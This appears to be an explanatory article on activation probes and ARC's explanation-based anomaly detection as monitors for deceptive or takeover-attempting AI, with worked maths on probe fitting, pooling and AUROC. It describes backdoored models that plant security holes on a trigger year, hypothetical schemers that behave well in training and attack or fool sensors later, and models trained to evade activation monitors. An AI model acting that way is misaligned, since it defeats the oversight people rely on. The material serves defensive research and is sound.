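# Activation probes as run-time monitors for harmful and deceptive AI actions, compared with explanation-based anomaly detection

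## How a monitor reads a model's internal state

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and turns them into a score for some property of that text, such as whether the model is lying or helping with a cyberattack. Researchers first used probes to study what information a neural network holds and where. Probes have since become run-time monitors, which score a model's traffic while people are using it and raise an alarm when the score is high (Checkervarty, 2026, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*). Explanation-based anomaly detection, proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is meant to do the same job by raising an alarm when a model produces an output for reasons unlike those behind its normal behaviour.

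Much of the interest in such monitors comes from AI control, a branch of AI safety. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, describes control as designing protections on the assumption that models might be scheming, instead of trusting training alone to make them safe. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned.

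### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bank" depend on whether the earlier text was about rivers or money. The model uses the last layer's numbers for the last token to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

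An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Papers also call it a hidden state, or refer to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its contribution. A 500-token answer gives 500 activations at every layer, each thousands of numbers long in a large model. Most probes use a small part of this. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by cross-validation. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also used one layer from the middle. The usual reason for this choice is that abstract properties of a text take several layers to form, but no single depth is always best. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared layers one-fifth and two-thirds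 of the way up the model and found that the better choice depended on the kind of lie.

Reading activations takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. Kramár and colleagues point out that screening all traffic with a second language model of similar ability can double the cost. Their best probes performed comparably to such classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. McKenzie and colleagues report a saving of six orders of magnitude on their own task, identifying conversations where a mistake could do serious harm.

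Probes are also attractive because harmful outputs can look harmless. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with a hidden security hole when it gave 2024. The two versions look much alike, and a reader has to know the relevant attack to spot the hole. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), two models trained to have different hidden goals both deny having the same goal, though only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so the text alone doesn't show which model is lying. A probe separated the lies from the true denials almost perfectly.

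Anthropic suggests that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without representing the deception internally, which would explain why its activations could differ even when its words do not. This is a hypothesis about models nobody has yet examined, and Anthropic calls it an open question for deception that arises without anyone planting it.

### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear. Write x for an activation and w for a list of weights of the same length. The probe computes

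score = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by the matching weight and adding up the products, and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises the alarm. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. The method depends on the model encoding the property in question roughly along one direction, which often holds, though nothing guarantees it.

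To find w and b, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. They then usually fit the probe by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A training program adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label) over all the examples. Confident mistakes raise this average the most. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if its correct label gets a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if its correct label gets 1%.

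The main alternative, the difference between class means, needs no training loop. It averages the harmful activations to get μ₊ and the harmless ones to get μ₋, then sets w = μ₊ − μ₋. For example, if each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the harmful examples averaged (4, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), then w would be (3, 0). The second number has the same average in both groups, so it does not affect the score. A new activation of (2, 7) scores w·x = 6. The midpoint between the two means scores 7.5, so a threshold set there would not flag the new activation. Anthropic built one detector this way from two texts, one in which an AI answers "no" when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers "yes". The probe is the difference between the two texts' activations at the final token.

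These two fits are more closely related than they look. Logistic regression normally includes a penalty, λ|w|², that keeps the weights small. If λ is very large, w shrinks towards zero, and near zero log(1 + e^(−z)) is approximately log 2 − z/2. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the quantity to minimise becomes roughly

log 2 − ¼ w·(μ₊ − μ₋) + λ|w|²

and its minimum is at w = (μ₊ − μ₋)/(8λ). That is the difference between the means again, on a smaller scale. With a weak penalty, logistic regression is free to use any combination of features that happens to separate the training examples. This helps on similar text and can hurt elsewhere.

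Some evidence favours the cruder fit, the difference between means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that on true and false factual statements it generalised at least as well as other probes, and that its direction had more causal influence on the model's output. Mallen and Belrose (2023) found that it generalised best of the methods they compared. However, the choice of fit cannot make up for badly matched training data. On four sets of lies, Moustafa and colleagues got average results no better than guessing with either fit, although probes that they trained on part of each test set and applied after a follow-up question did well.

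### From many token scores to one

A probe scores every token, but an overseer wants one verdict per response. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. Another way is to take the maximum, so that the verdict depends only on the highest-scoring token. McKenzie and colleagues tried a compromise between the two, the highest average over any window of 40 consecutive tokens. Some newer designs learn from data how much weight to give each token.

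The choice between the mean and the maximum matters a great deal when the harmful part is short. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token response score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.94, close to the −1 of a wholly harmless response, while the maximum is 5. But one stray high score also raises the maximum of a harmless response, and longer responses are more likely to contain one.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts padded with computer code, many of them to nearly a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of the cyberattack requests in these prompts. Smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens and then taking the maximum reduced the misses to 1.73%, but raised the share of long harmless prompts that were flagged from 0.5% to 13.55%.

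The mean can be the better choice for ordinary conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found it among their strongest options, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Using the last token alone consistently performed badly. The maximum came close on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may reveal the stakes. Choosing a pooling rule therefore requires guessing in advance whether the harm will be spread through the text or concentrated in a few words.

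### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Suppose a probe gives four harmful responses the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Everything then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
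|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has four harmful and five harmless responses, which make 20 pairs. The harmful responses at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five harmless ones, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The harmful response therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

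Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on these measures, recommends AUROC for comparing classifiers when the data are roughly balanced between the classes. Real traffic is far from balanced, and a monitor has to work at a low false positive rate, where AUROC is a poor guide to performance. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with the probe's rates would raise more than 200 false alarms for every real one, which may be too many to act on.

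### Where the examples come from

On-policy text is text that the monitored model wrote, and off-policy text is text that a person or another model wrote. Developers can run off-policy text through the monitored model and record the activations. A monitor that screens a model's answers reads on-policy text once deployed, but its training data are mostly off-policy, because models rarely deceive spontaneously and there is little real misconduct to collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, and the collection was entirely off-policy for almost every model they probed.

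If people wrote all the harmful examples and the model wrote all the harmless ones, a probe could score perfectly in training by detecting authorship, and would then miss harmful text that the model wrote itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding off-policy examples, which the model did not write, to the parts of their collection that included model-written lies. The problem is worst for coup probes, whose training examples are human-written scenes of catastrophic actions that the model may never have come close to taking.

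The variety of training examples matters more than their number. Checkervarty trained probes for three properties on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. On Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, 80 conversations were nearly enough to detect high-stakes situations or harmful replies, but a probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more. The difference depended mostly on how well training on one kind of case carried over to others. Within a single kind, around ten examples brought half the achievable gain for all three properties. High-stakes examples of one kind largely covered the others, but a reply can fail to follow an instruction in ways that have little in common, and the probe needed examples of each. Nobody knows in advance how well training on one kind of sabotage by a capable model would carry over to other kinds.

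A probe needs examples of harm, whereas an anomaly detector needs a trusted set of examples on which developers know or assume that the model behaves as it should. The detector flags departures from that set. In ARC's version, these are outputs that an explanation of the model's normal behaviour does not cover. Developers do not have to anticipate the harm, but the trusted set must be broad enough that the detector does not flag harmless inputs just because they are new. Mallen and Belrose tried both approaches on models trained to make systematic errors in mathematics whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes recovered the correct answers from the activations, and an anomaly detector flagged the untruthful outputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

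## The argument for training probes on invented takeover attempts

A developer who wants a probe for takeover attempts has no real attempts to train it on. Fabien Roger, who worked at Redwood Research, proposed in *Coup probes trained off-policy* (2023) that people write fictional ones for training. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with first describing the idea.

Developers would first guess how a model might try to gain power, such as by planting a serious security hole in a codebase and exploiting it, or by talking users into helping it. They would write examples of such acts, run them through the model alongside a sample of its ordinary outputs, and fit a linear probe to the activations without changing the model's weights. In use, the probe would score every action, and people would carefully examine the most suspicious 1% before those actions reached the software through which the model edits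 code or stores memories.

The argument is that a probe can be trained on a model's activations as it reads invented takeover attempts, even if the model might never have written them itself. A model able to plan a takeover presumably has some internal representation of what a takeover is, and part of that representation should be active while the model reads an example. A probe fitted to those activations may capture part of the concept, and would then also respond when the model acted on it unprompted. Besides the usual assumption behind a linear probe, this requires that reading about a takeover and attempting one activate some of the same internal representation.

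Roger meant coup probes to complement two monitors that read text. A weaker model that the developer trusts can judge the outputs, but it may miss a subtle attack. A second copy of the strong model could recognize the attack, but it might deliberately give a false verdict. A probe uses the strong model's internal representation of the text instead of a written verdict.

### Rare failures and expensive review

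The proposal suits a situation in which the developer fears a specific catastrophic act but cannot get the model to attempt it in testing. In this situation, experts can reliably tell whether an output is an attack, but the work is so slow that they can check only about 1% of outputs, and a handful of bad actions would be enough to do the damage.

If causing the damage took many bad actions, random checks would be enough. If reviewers inspect a random 1% of outputs, their chance of seeing at least one of n bad actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% for 300 bad actions and 63% for 100, but just under 5% for five and 1% for one. A probe would help by letting reviewers spend the same effort on outputs that are more likely to be bad.

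A coup probe needs high recall above all, because a missed attempt could be irreversible, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. The filters that companies run on user traffic, by contrast, need a very low false positive rate, because customers resent having harmless requests flagged. Even a perfect coup probe would be little use if reviewers could not recognise the attacks it flagged. Roger acknowledges that the proposal does not cover attacks that are hard to recognise, or harm spread thinly over many outputs.

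Roger put the chance that a coup probe would catch the first real attempt at about 50%, at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure is a guess, and the post's only test used a small model and advice about theft. If the guess were right, the probe would be about fifty times as likely as random checks to catch the attempt for the same reviewing effort. Catching it would also give developers evidence that the model is dangerous and a real example to add to the training set. He concluded that AI companies should either stop or use such probes on top of more robust protections.

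### Would the probe recognise a real attempt?

A coup probe may learn the authorship shortcut and detect what "looks like a takeover written by a human", which the model's own attempt would match only in part. Roger called this the big question and admitted there is no clear way to rule it out. He hoped that the probe might learn a mixture, perhaps 90% "human-made takeover" and 10% "takeover", and that the 10% might be enough.

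A faint takeover signal could be enough if the probe's scores vary little on ordinary outputs, because the alarm threshold depends only on those scores. Suppose ordinary outputs score 0 on average and real attempts average 0.1, with the whole difference coming from the "takeover" part of the signal. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at about 0.047, and the probe catches nearly every attempt. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.23 and the probe catches only about 9% of attempts.

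Developers can also improve the examples. Roger suggests using AI to make them less obviously human-written, and training a smaller model on them to check for accidental giveaways. He also suggests paraphrasing the deployed model's inputs and outputs, running the paraphrases through the model and probing those activations instead. The probe would then run on off-policy text in deployment as well as in training. However, this requires running the model twice, which loses much of the compute a probe saves. Anthropic later built its defection probes from generic question-and-answer pairs, without any scenes of harm.

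Some evidence suggests that invented examples can work. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that they generalised robustly to varied real ones. But these probes were trained to detect high stakes, which are often clear from a conversation's wording. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of an experiment on eight kinds of model behaviour, distinguishes behaviours that are evident in the text from those that the text leaves ambiguous. This distinction, together with the match between training and test domains, is meant to explain why some off-policy probes are reliable while others fail abruptly on tests that look similar.

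Takeover attempts could be obvious or hard to recognize. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server leaves a clear trace in its commands, but a deliberate security hole can look like an honest mistake. Human-written examples are probably most reliable for the obvious attempts, which a monitor reading the text has the best chance of catching anyway.

A probe may also respond to words associated with harm. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, built an indicator of immorality from a model's activations. The indicator became active when the model considered threatening children with a gun, but also on the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They suggested that the indicator might not reliably track intent.

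### Could the model hide from the probe?

A model that can plot might also be able to keep its activations from looking suspicious. Roger replies that training teaches a model to control the tokens it outputs, not the activations at its intermediate layers. He compares the model's task to a person trying to fool a probe inside their own brain, but doubts that his reply holds for AIs massively smarter than humans. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that researchers have since trained models that escape activation monitors.

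The brain comparison is most persuasive if the probe reads the information the model uses to plan, because fooling the probe would then require spoiling the plan. If the probe reads something that only accompanies planning, its score could fall while the plan stayed intact. Many directions can separate the same training examples, so the strength of the comparison depends on which one the fit selects.

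### What strong regularisation does

Probes are often thought to find only correlates of a property. When researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations, a new probe can often still detect the property. Roger attributes this to weak L2 regularisation, the penalty λ|w|². With a very strong penalty, the probe's direction becomes that of the difference between the class means, even when the numbers of harmful and harmless examples are unequal.

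Let p be the share of training examples that are harmful. The fit minimises

L = −p · mean₊[log σ(w·x + b)] − (1 − p) · mean₋[log(1 − σ(w·x + b))] + λ|w|²

where mean₊ and mean₋ are averages over the harmful and the harmless examples. A very large λ again keeps u = w·x close to zero for most inputs, where straight lines approximate the two logarithms well:

−log σ(b + u) ≈ −log σ(b) − (1 − σ(b))u

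−log(1 − σ(b + u)) ≈ −log(1 − σ(b)) + σ(b)u

Both lines are linear in x, so averaging them leaves only the class means μ₊ and μ₋:

L ≈ −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b)) − w·[p(1 − σ(b))μ₊ − (1 − p)σ(b)μ₋] + λ|w|²

Because w is tiny, the first two terms settle the value of b. They are smallest when σ(b) = p, which means that a probe with almost no weights simply predicts the overall share of harmful examples. Substituting p for σ(b) gives

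L ≈ constant − p(1 − p) w·(μ₊ − μ₋) + λ|w|²

and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2λ)

When the two classes are the same size, p = ½ and this becomes (μ₊ − μ₋)/(8λ). If only 4% of the examples are harmful, w is about 15% as long but points the same way. The penalty limits the length of w without favouring any direction, so the class means alone determine its direction.

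With a weaker penalty the curvature of the logarithms starts to matter. Keeping the next term of the approximation gives, up to scale,

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), with κ = 2λ/(p(1 − p))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together, and I is the identity matrix. When κ is large, Σ has little effect and w points along the difference between the means, μ₊ − μ₋. As κ shrinks, w turns towards Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which cancels out variation unrelated to harm. Fel and colleagues call the difference between the means the pattern, because activations move along it when the concept changes. They call Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) the filter, because the concept is easiest to read from that direction.

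For example, suppose each activation is (t + n, n), where t is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, and n is unrelated noise that averages zero. The filter, (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers t exactly. The difference between the means is (2, 0), and its score, 2(t + n), is noisy, so the filter is the better detector here. But deleting the filter's direction from the activations leaves (t/2 + n, t/2 + n), from which another linear probe can still partly read t. Deleting the direction (2, 0) leaves (0, n), which contains no information about t.

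This illustrates a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if the classes have the same mean. (For a convex measure, a linear predictor's average error on a class is at least its error at the class mean, so if the means are identical, some constant guess does at least as well.) Deleting one direction makes two different means equal only if that direction is the difference between them. A strongly regularised probe therefore finds the one direction whose deletion removes all the linearly readable information about the label.

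Roger goes too far in concluding that probes are causal if developers regularise them enough. According to *LEACE*, a model can use a concept only if its activations contain information about it, but they may contain that information without the model using it. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that nonlinear predictors may still recover a label after the class means have become equal. Finally, the theorem is about deleting a direction, and does not prove that a model would have to damage its own plan to get a lower score.

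The derivation does show that a probe's good accuracy is no evidence that it has found a particular direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a logistic-regression probe for true statements whose training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at four settings of the regularization penalty, including no penalty. But the features the probe relied on were not well defined unless the penalty setting was fixed.

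### The exchange with Andy Zou

A reader of the post asked how coup probes differ from representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues had introduced a month earlier. Representation engineering finds directions with a method called linear artificial tomography, which typically uses pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie. The method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. It usually needs 5 to 128 examples and no labels.

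Roger considered the method in *Representation Engineering* to be ordinary probing with paired data and a slightly fancier objective, so he thought most arguments against coup probes would apply to it too. Andy Zou, the paper's lead author, agreed that probes belong to the same family of methods but thought that equating the two was an oversimplification. He replied that his method often works without labels, while ordinary linear probes often generalise poorly and are ineffective for controlling a model.

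Zou and his colleagues looked for a direction in Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations that represents how good or bad a situation is. Logistic regression found the direction that classified new examples most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour. The difference between the average activations of the two classes did best overall across tests of classification, steering and removal.

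Roger used the same result to argue against Zou's method. If a direction generalises better because it influences the model's behaviour, developers should use the difference between means, which is just logistic regression with a strong penalty. If it doesn't, the monitor only needs to correlate with harm, and Zou's method was less accurate on data similar to its training data. Roger also saw little use for unlabelled data, since the people who write the scenes already know which ones show takeover attempts. Clean pairs are harder to obtain, because a takeover attempt has no natural counterpart that differs only in being harmless.

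Roger has the stronger argument about labels. It is less clear whether probes that influence behaviour more also detect it better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic-regression and difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On unfamiliar data, the best logistic-regression probes reached an AUROC of 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high stakes, against 0.696 and 0.737 for the best difference-of-means probes. The difference of means was better at steering both. But for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the difference of means detected best and a logistic-regression probe with learned token weights steered best.

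On unfamiliar data about deception and high stakes, even the successful steering barely changed the text that the model wrote, although it did change the model's judgement of a transcript. These results come from one small model, and the sycophancy result may be partly due to its templated replies, in which the telltale word usually comes at the end. Still, they give little reason to assume that the direction with the most influence on the model will also be the best for detection. Nobody can run this comparison directly for coup probes, because there are no real takeover attempts to score.

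## The argument for flagging behaviour that arises for unusual reasons

A coup probe depends on people thinking of the right takeover attempts to write down. ARC's proposal, which its founder Paul Christiano set out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), starts instead with an explanation of the good behaviour in the trusted set. Developers would treat a new output as suspect if that explanation did not also account for it, even if nobody could see anything wrong with the output.

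Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general name for detecting outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows about a situation that people cannot check for themselves.

### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owners use its predictions to choose plans for protecting the diamond. A plan that stops a robber and a plan that feeds the cameras a false picture can lead to the same predicted images, so the owners cannot tell from the images alone which plan is better.

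The camera images form a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels make up a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond stays the same from one frame to the next. When nobody has touched the cameras, this happens because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The images stay the same but the atoms don't, so the normal reason no longer explains the steady picture. This is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because disturbances are small, but the swap was a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

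The diamond stands for whatever people care about but can observe only through sensors. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, said in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan that it represents a human who is happy, healthy and alive. He was worried about an AI that harms people and also hacks every instrument that would reveal the harm.

The formal version replaces the diamond with a function. Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output on input x, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be the trusted set and E[f] the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

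f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. Suppose f averages 0.8 on the trusted set and equals 1.0 on x*. If a strong lock and an alert guard, both familiar from D, account for 0.19 of the 0.2 difference, the prediction is normal. If they account for only 0.01, something else raised it.

Looking for behaviour that arises for unusual reasons differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in its normal way, and vice versa. Looking for unusual activations comes closer to the goal but may not be enough, for two reasons Eric Neyman of ARC gives in his talk *Heuristic Arguments*. A simple outlier detector gives every direction in activation space the same weight, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. The anomaly may also lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

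Suppose three activations take the values (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) equally often on trusted data. Their product is always 1. A new input gives (−1, −1, −1), whose product is −1. A detector that uses only averages and covariances would not flag the new point, because it is exactly as far from the average as the trusted ones. Neyman hopes to find the features that explain the model's good performance and look for outliers among those.

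### Explanations weaker than proofs

ARC uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model's weights produce a certain pattern of outputs on a certain kind of input. "It was trained to be accurate" would not count, because the weights determine the model's behaviour regardless of how they came about.

ARC does not expect to prove such things about a large network. In the interview, Filan raised the example of a ball rolling down a ramp. Xu replied that proving its final speed in a detailed simulation would essentially mean running the whole simulation, particle by particle. A physicist would instead ignore air and friction, set the potential energy lost equal to the kinetic energy gained, and get a good estimate. If someone then mentioned a strong wind, the physicist would revise the estimate. ARC calls this kind of argument heuristic. Unlike a valid proof, it gives a best guess that later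 arguments can overturn.

ARC's attempts to make this precise begin with the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. For two quantities A and B, the default estimate of the average of their product is E[A]E[B]. The exact value is

E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B)

where the covariance measures how much A and B vary together. Suppose a camera shows the diamond in half the trusted cases, and a pressure plate registers its weight in half. If the two were independent, both sensors would report a diamond 25% of the time. If both actually do so 50% of the time, the extra 25 percentage points need an explanation, which is that one diamond sets off both sensors.

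A heuristic explanation of a neural network would consist of a great many interdependent corrections like this one. Even squaring a number requires a correction. If A is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is 0, so the default estimate for the average of A² is also 0. Adding the variance of A corrects the estimate to the true value, 1.

The plan assumes that such explanations exist. Christiano (2026) points out in *Returning to ARC* that physicists and mathematicians have nearly always eventually explained the surprising results of their computational experiments. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the belief that such results have explanations the no-coincidence principle. Explanations could exist but be impractical to find, and Christiano thinks the odds that anyone can find them for a trained network with reasonable effort are below even.

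### Testing whether the normal reasons are enough

A real explanation will contain many reasons, and developers will not know which are bad. Tampering may be one of these reasons even if no tampering occurred in the trusted examples, because the process that generated those examples could have produced it with some small probability. Christiano proposes treating any reason rare enough to be tampering as if it were tampering.

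In the simplest case, the diamond appears safe for one of N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N. The test has four steps:

1. Developers choose a number ε larger than the share of cases that bad reasons could account for in a carefully prepared trusted set.
2. They call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, meaning that the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + ... + p_N).
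3. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, they calculate how much of that appearance each plausibly good set explains, and take the minimum.
4. If the minimum is low, they raise the alarm.

Suppose there are four reasons and ε is 0.001. A plausibly good set must then explain at least 0.999 of the trusted behaviour.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | What remains without this reason | Still plausibly good? |
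|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.7000 | 0.3000 | No |
| The lock keeps the robber out | 0.2500 | 0.7500 | No |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.0495 | 0.9505 | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes |

Only two sets are plausibly good: the full list and the list without tampering. If a guard stops the robber, both sets contain the reason, so the minimum is 1 and the test raises no alarm. If someone tampers with the cameras, the set without tampering explains none of the result, so the minimum is 0 and the test raises an alarm. This doesn't require anyone to label tampering as bad or know what it looks like.

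Suppose that "a guard stops the robber" is really 99 different harmless defences, each with a probability of 0.0005 (still 0.0495 in total). Leaving out any one of them now leaves 0.9995, which is enough for a plausibly good set, so each defence sets off a false alarm when it is the one that works. On new cases with the same mix of reasons, the test would flag 5% of them, with 99 false alarms for every real case of tampering. Reducing ε to 0.0004 would stop the false alarms, but the test would also miss the tampering, because a plausibly good set could no longer leave out a reason with a probability of 0.0005.

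Christiano gives a more extreme version with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. A cleaner trusted set would let developers use a smaller ε. If tampering had a probability of only 0.0001 in the example, an ε of 0.0002 would catch it without flagging any of the 99 defences. Developers could also have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in the trusted set.

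In the example, the number of false alarms also depends on how the explanation is divided. The same events cause no false alarms if the guard counts as one reason, but 99 for every real alarm if it counts as 99 reasons. Xu doubts that a program's mechanisms can be counted this way and expects them to form layers that constantly interact. The division cannot be arbitrary either. If developers could exclude any single case from an explanation without weakening it much, they could always exclude the input they were testing, and the test would flag everything. Christiano therefore wants sub-explanations to resemble a choice of terms from a sum, but nobody has yet defined the terms for a real network.

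### A model with the same motive throughout

Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well only during training. He imagines a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which predicts videos accurately in training because it needs to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. During training, its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary. A detector might pick up that its answers in deployment vary because its strategy does.

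Filan objected that the reasoning might be the same in both cases. He described a model that plans every day to play nice until day 50 and then take over. On day 3, it checks the date and plays nice. On day 50, it follows the same plan and attacks, so it is not obvious that anything about its mechanism has changed.

Xu replied that a proper explanation of why the model never harmed anyone in training would have to mention the date check and the fact that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 the explanation fails, so the detector can raise the alarm without knowing what the model is about to do. He suggested flagging any change in an internal value that was essentially constant in training.

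This answers Filan's example but causes many false alarms. Xu himself pointed out, for example, that a model trained entirely before 2024 will see a new year on the first of January. He thinks flagging everything new is acceptable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Developers could inspect each anomaly and add the harmless ones to an approved list. With a million trusted examples, he estimates a false positive rate of around one in a million, because anything more common would probably have appeared among them.

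That estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause frequent false alarms. With a million equally common harmless mechanisms, a million random examples would miss about 37% of them, so about 37% of new cases would trigger an alarm. Developers could reduce the false alarm rate by collecting more examples, as Xu suggests, but the number needed again depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's behaviour.

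David Matolcsi's series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) takes the objection further. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. He argues that a scheming model cooperates in training and attacks later for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to cover harmless new situations may also cover the attack, while one narrow enough to exclude the attack may cause constant false alarms. Matolcsi grants that some definition may avoid both problems but sees no reason to assume that one exists. He adds that the model might have carried out small, invisible acts of sabotage in training, in which case an attack would not be entirely new.

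Xu's reply works best when the model's good behaviour depends on a distinct fact, such as the date or a belief that it cannot yet win. It is weaker if the trusted set already contains scattered hostile acts, because the explanation of "normal" behaviour would then include them. ARC assumes that the set contains none. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, agreed with Matolcsi that false positives were among the most serious problems.

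### Good solutions that are new

An AI may need to do something unprecedented for good reasons. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and then a robber arrives and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond appears safe for a new reason, as it would if the AI had tampered with the cameras. Christiano concedes that the detector might rate both as equally suspicious, and considers this a much more severe source of false alarms than a long list of small reasons. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and people would want the AI to do something drastic about it but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

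Developers could accept the false alarms if they only want to catch a model that turns on them. They would flag every unfamiliar situation and examine it more closely. This does not help when people cannot tell whether the flagged plan is good, and the proposal was meant particularly for those cases.

The more ambitious answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. Xu writes that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason". Developers would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. In the trusted set, the sensors agree because both respond to the diamond. A clever defence also works by keeping the diamond in place, so its effects on the two sensors pass through the same point, whereas tampering affects each sensor separately.

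Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that keeps the robber out. Lever four switches on the camera's signal, and lever five the plate's. An AI looking for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond would pull levers four and five and let the robber take the diamond.

The modified test considers only explanations that explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors reported a diamond, and that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among these, developers look for the one that does least to explain why both sensors are on together.

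If the AI builds the wall, any explanation of the separate readings must include the fact that the wall kept the diamond in place. It must also include the link from the diamond to both sensors together, because that link explains nearly all the trusted cases. Every permitted explanation therefore accounts for the joint reading, and the test accepts the plan.

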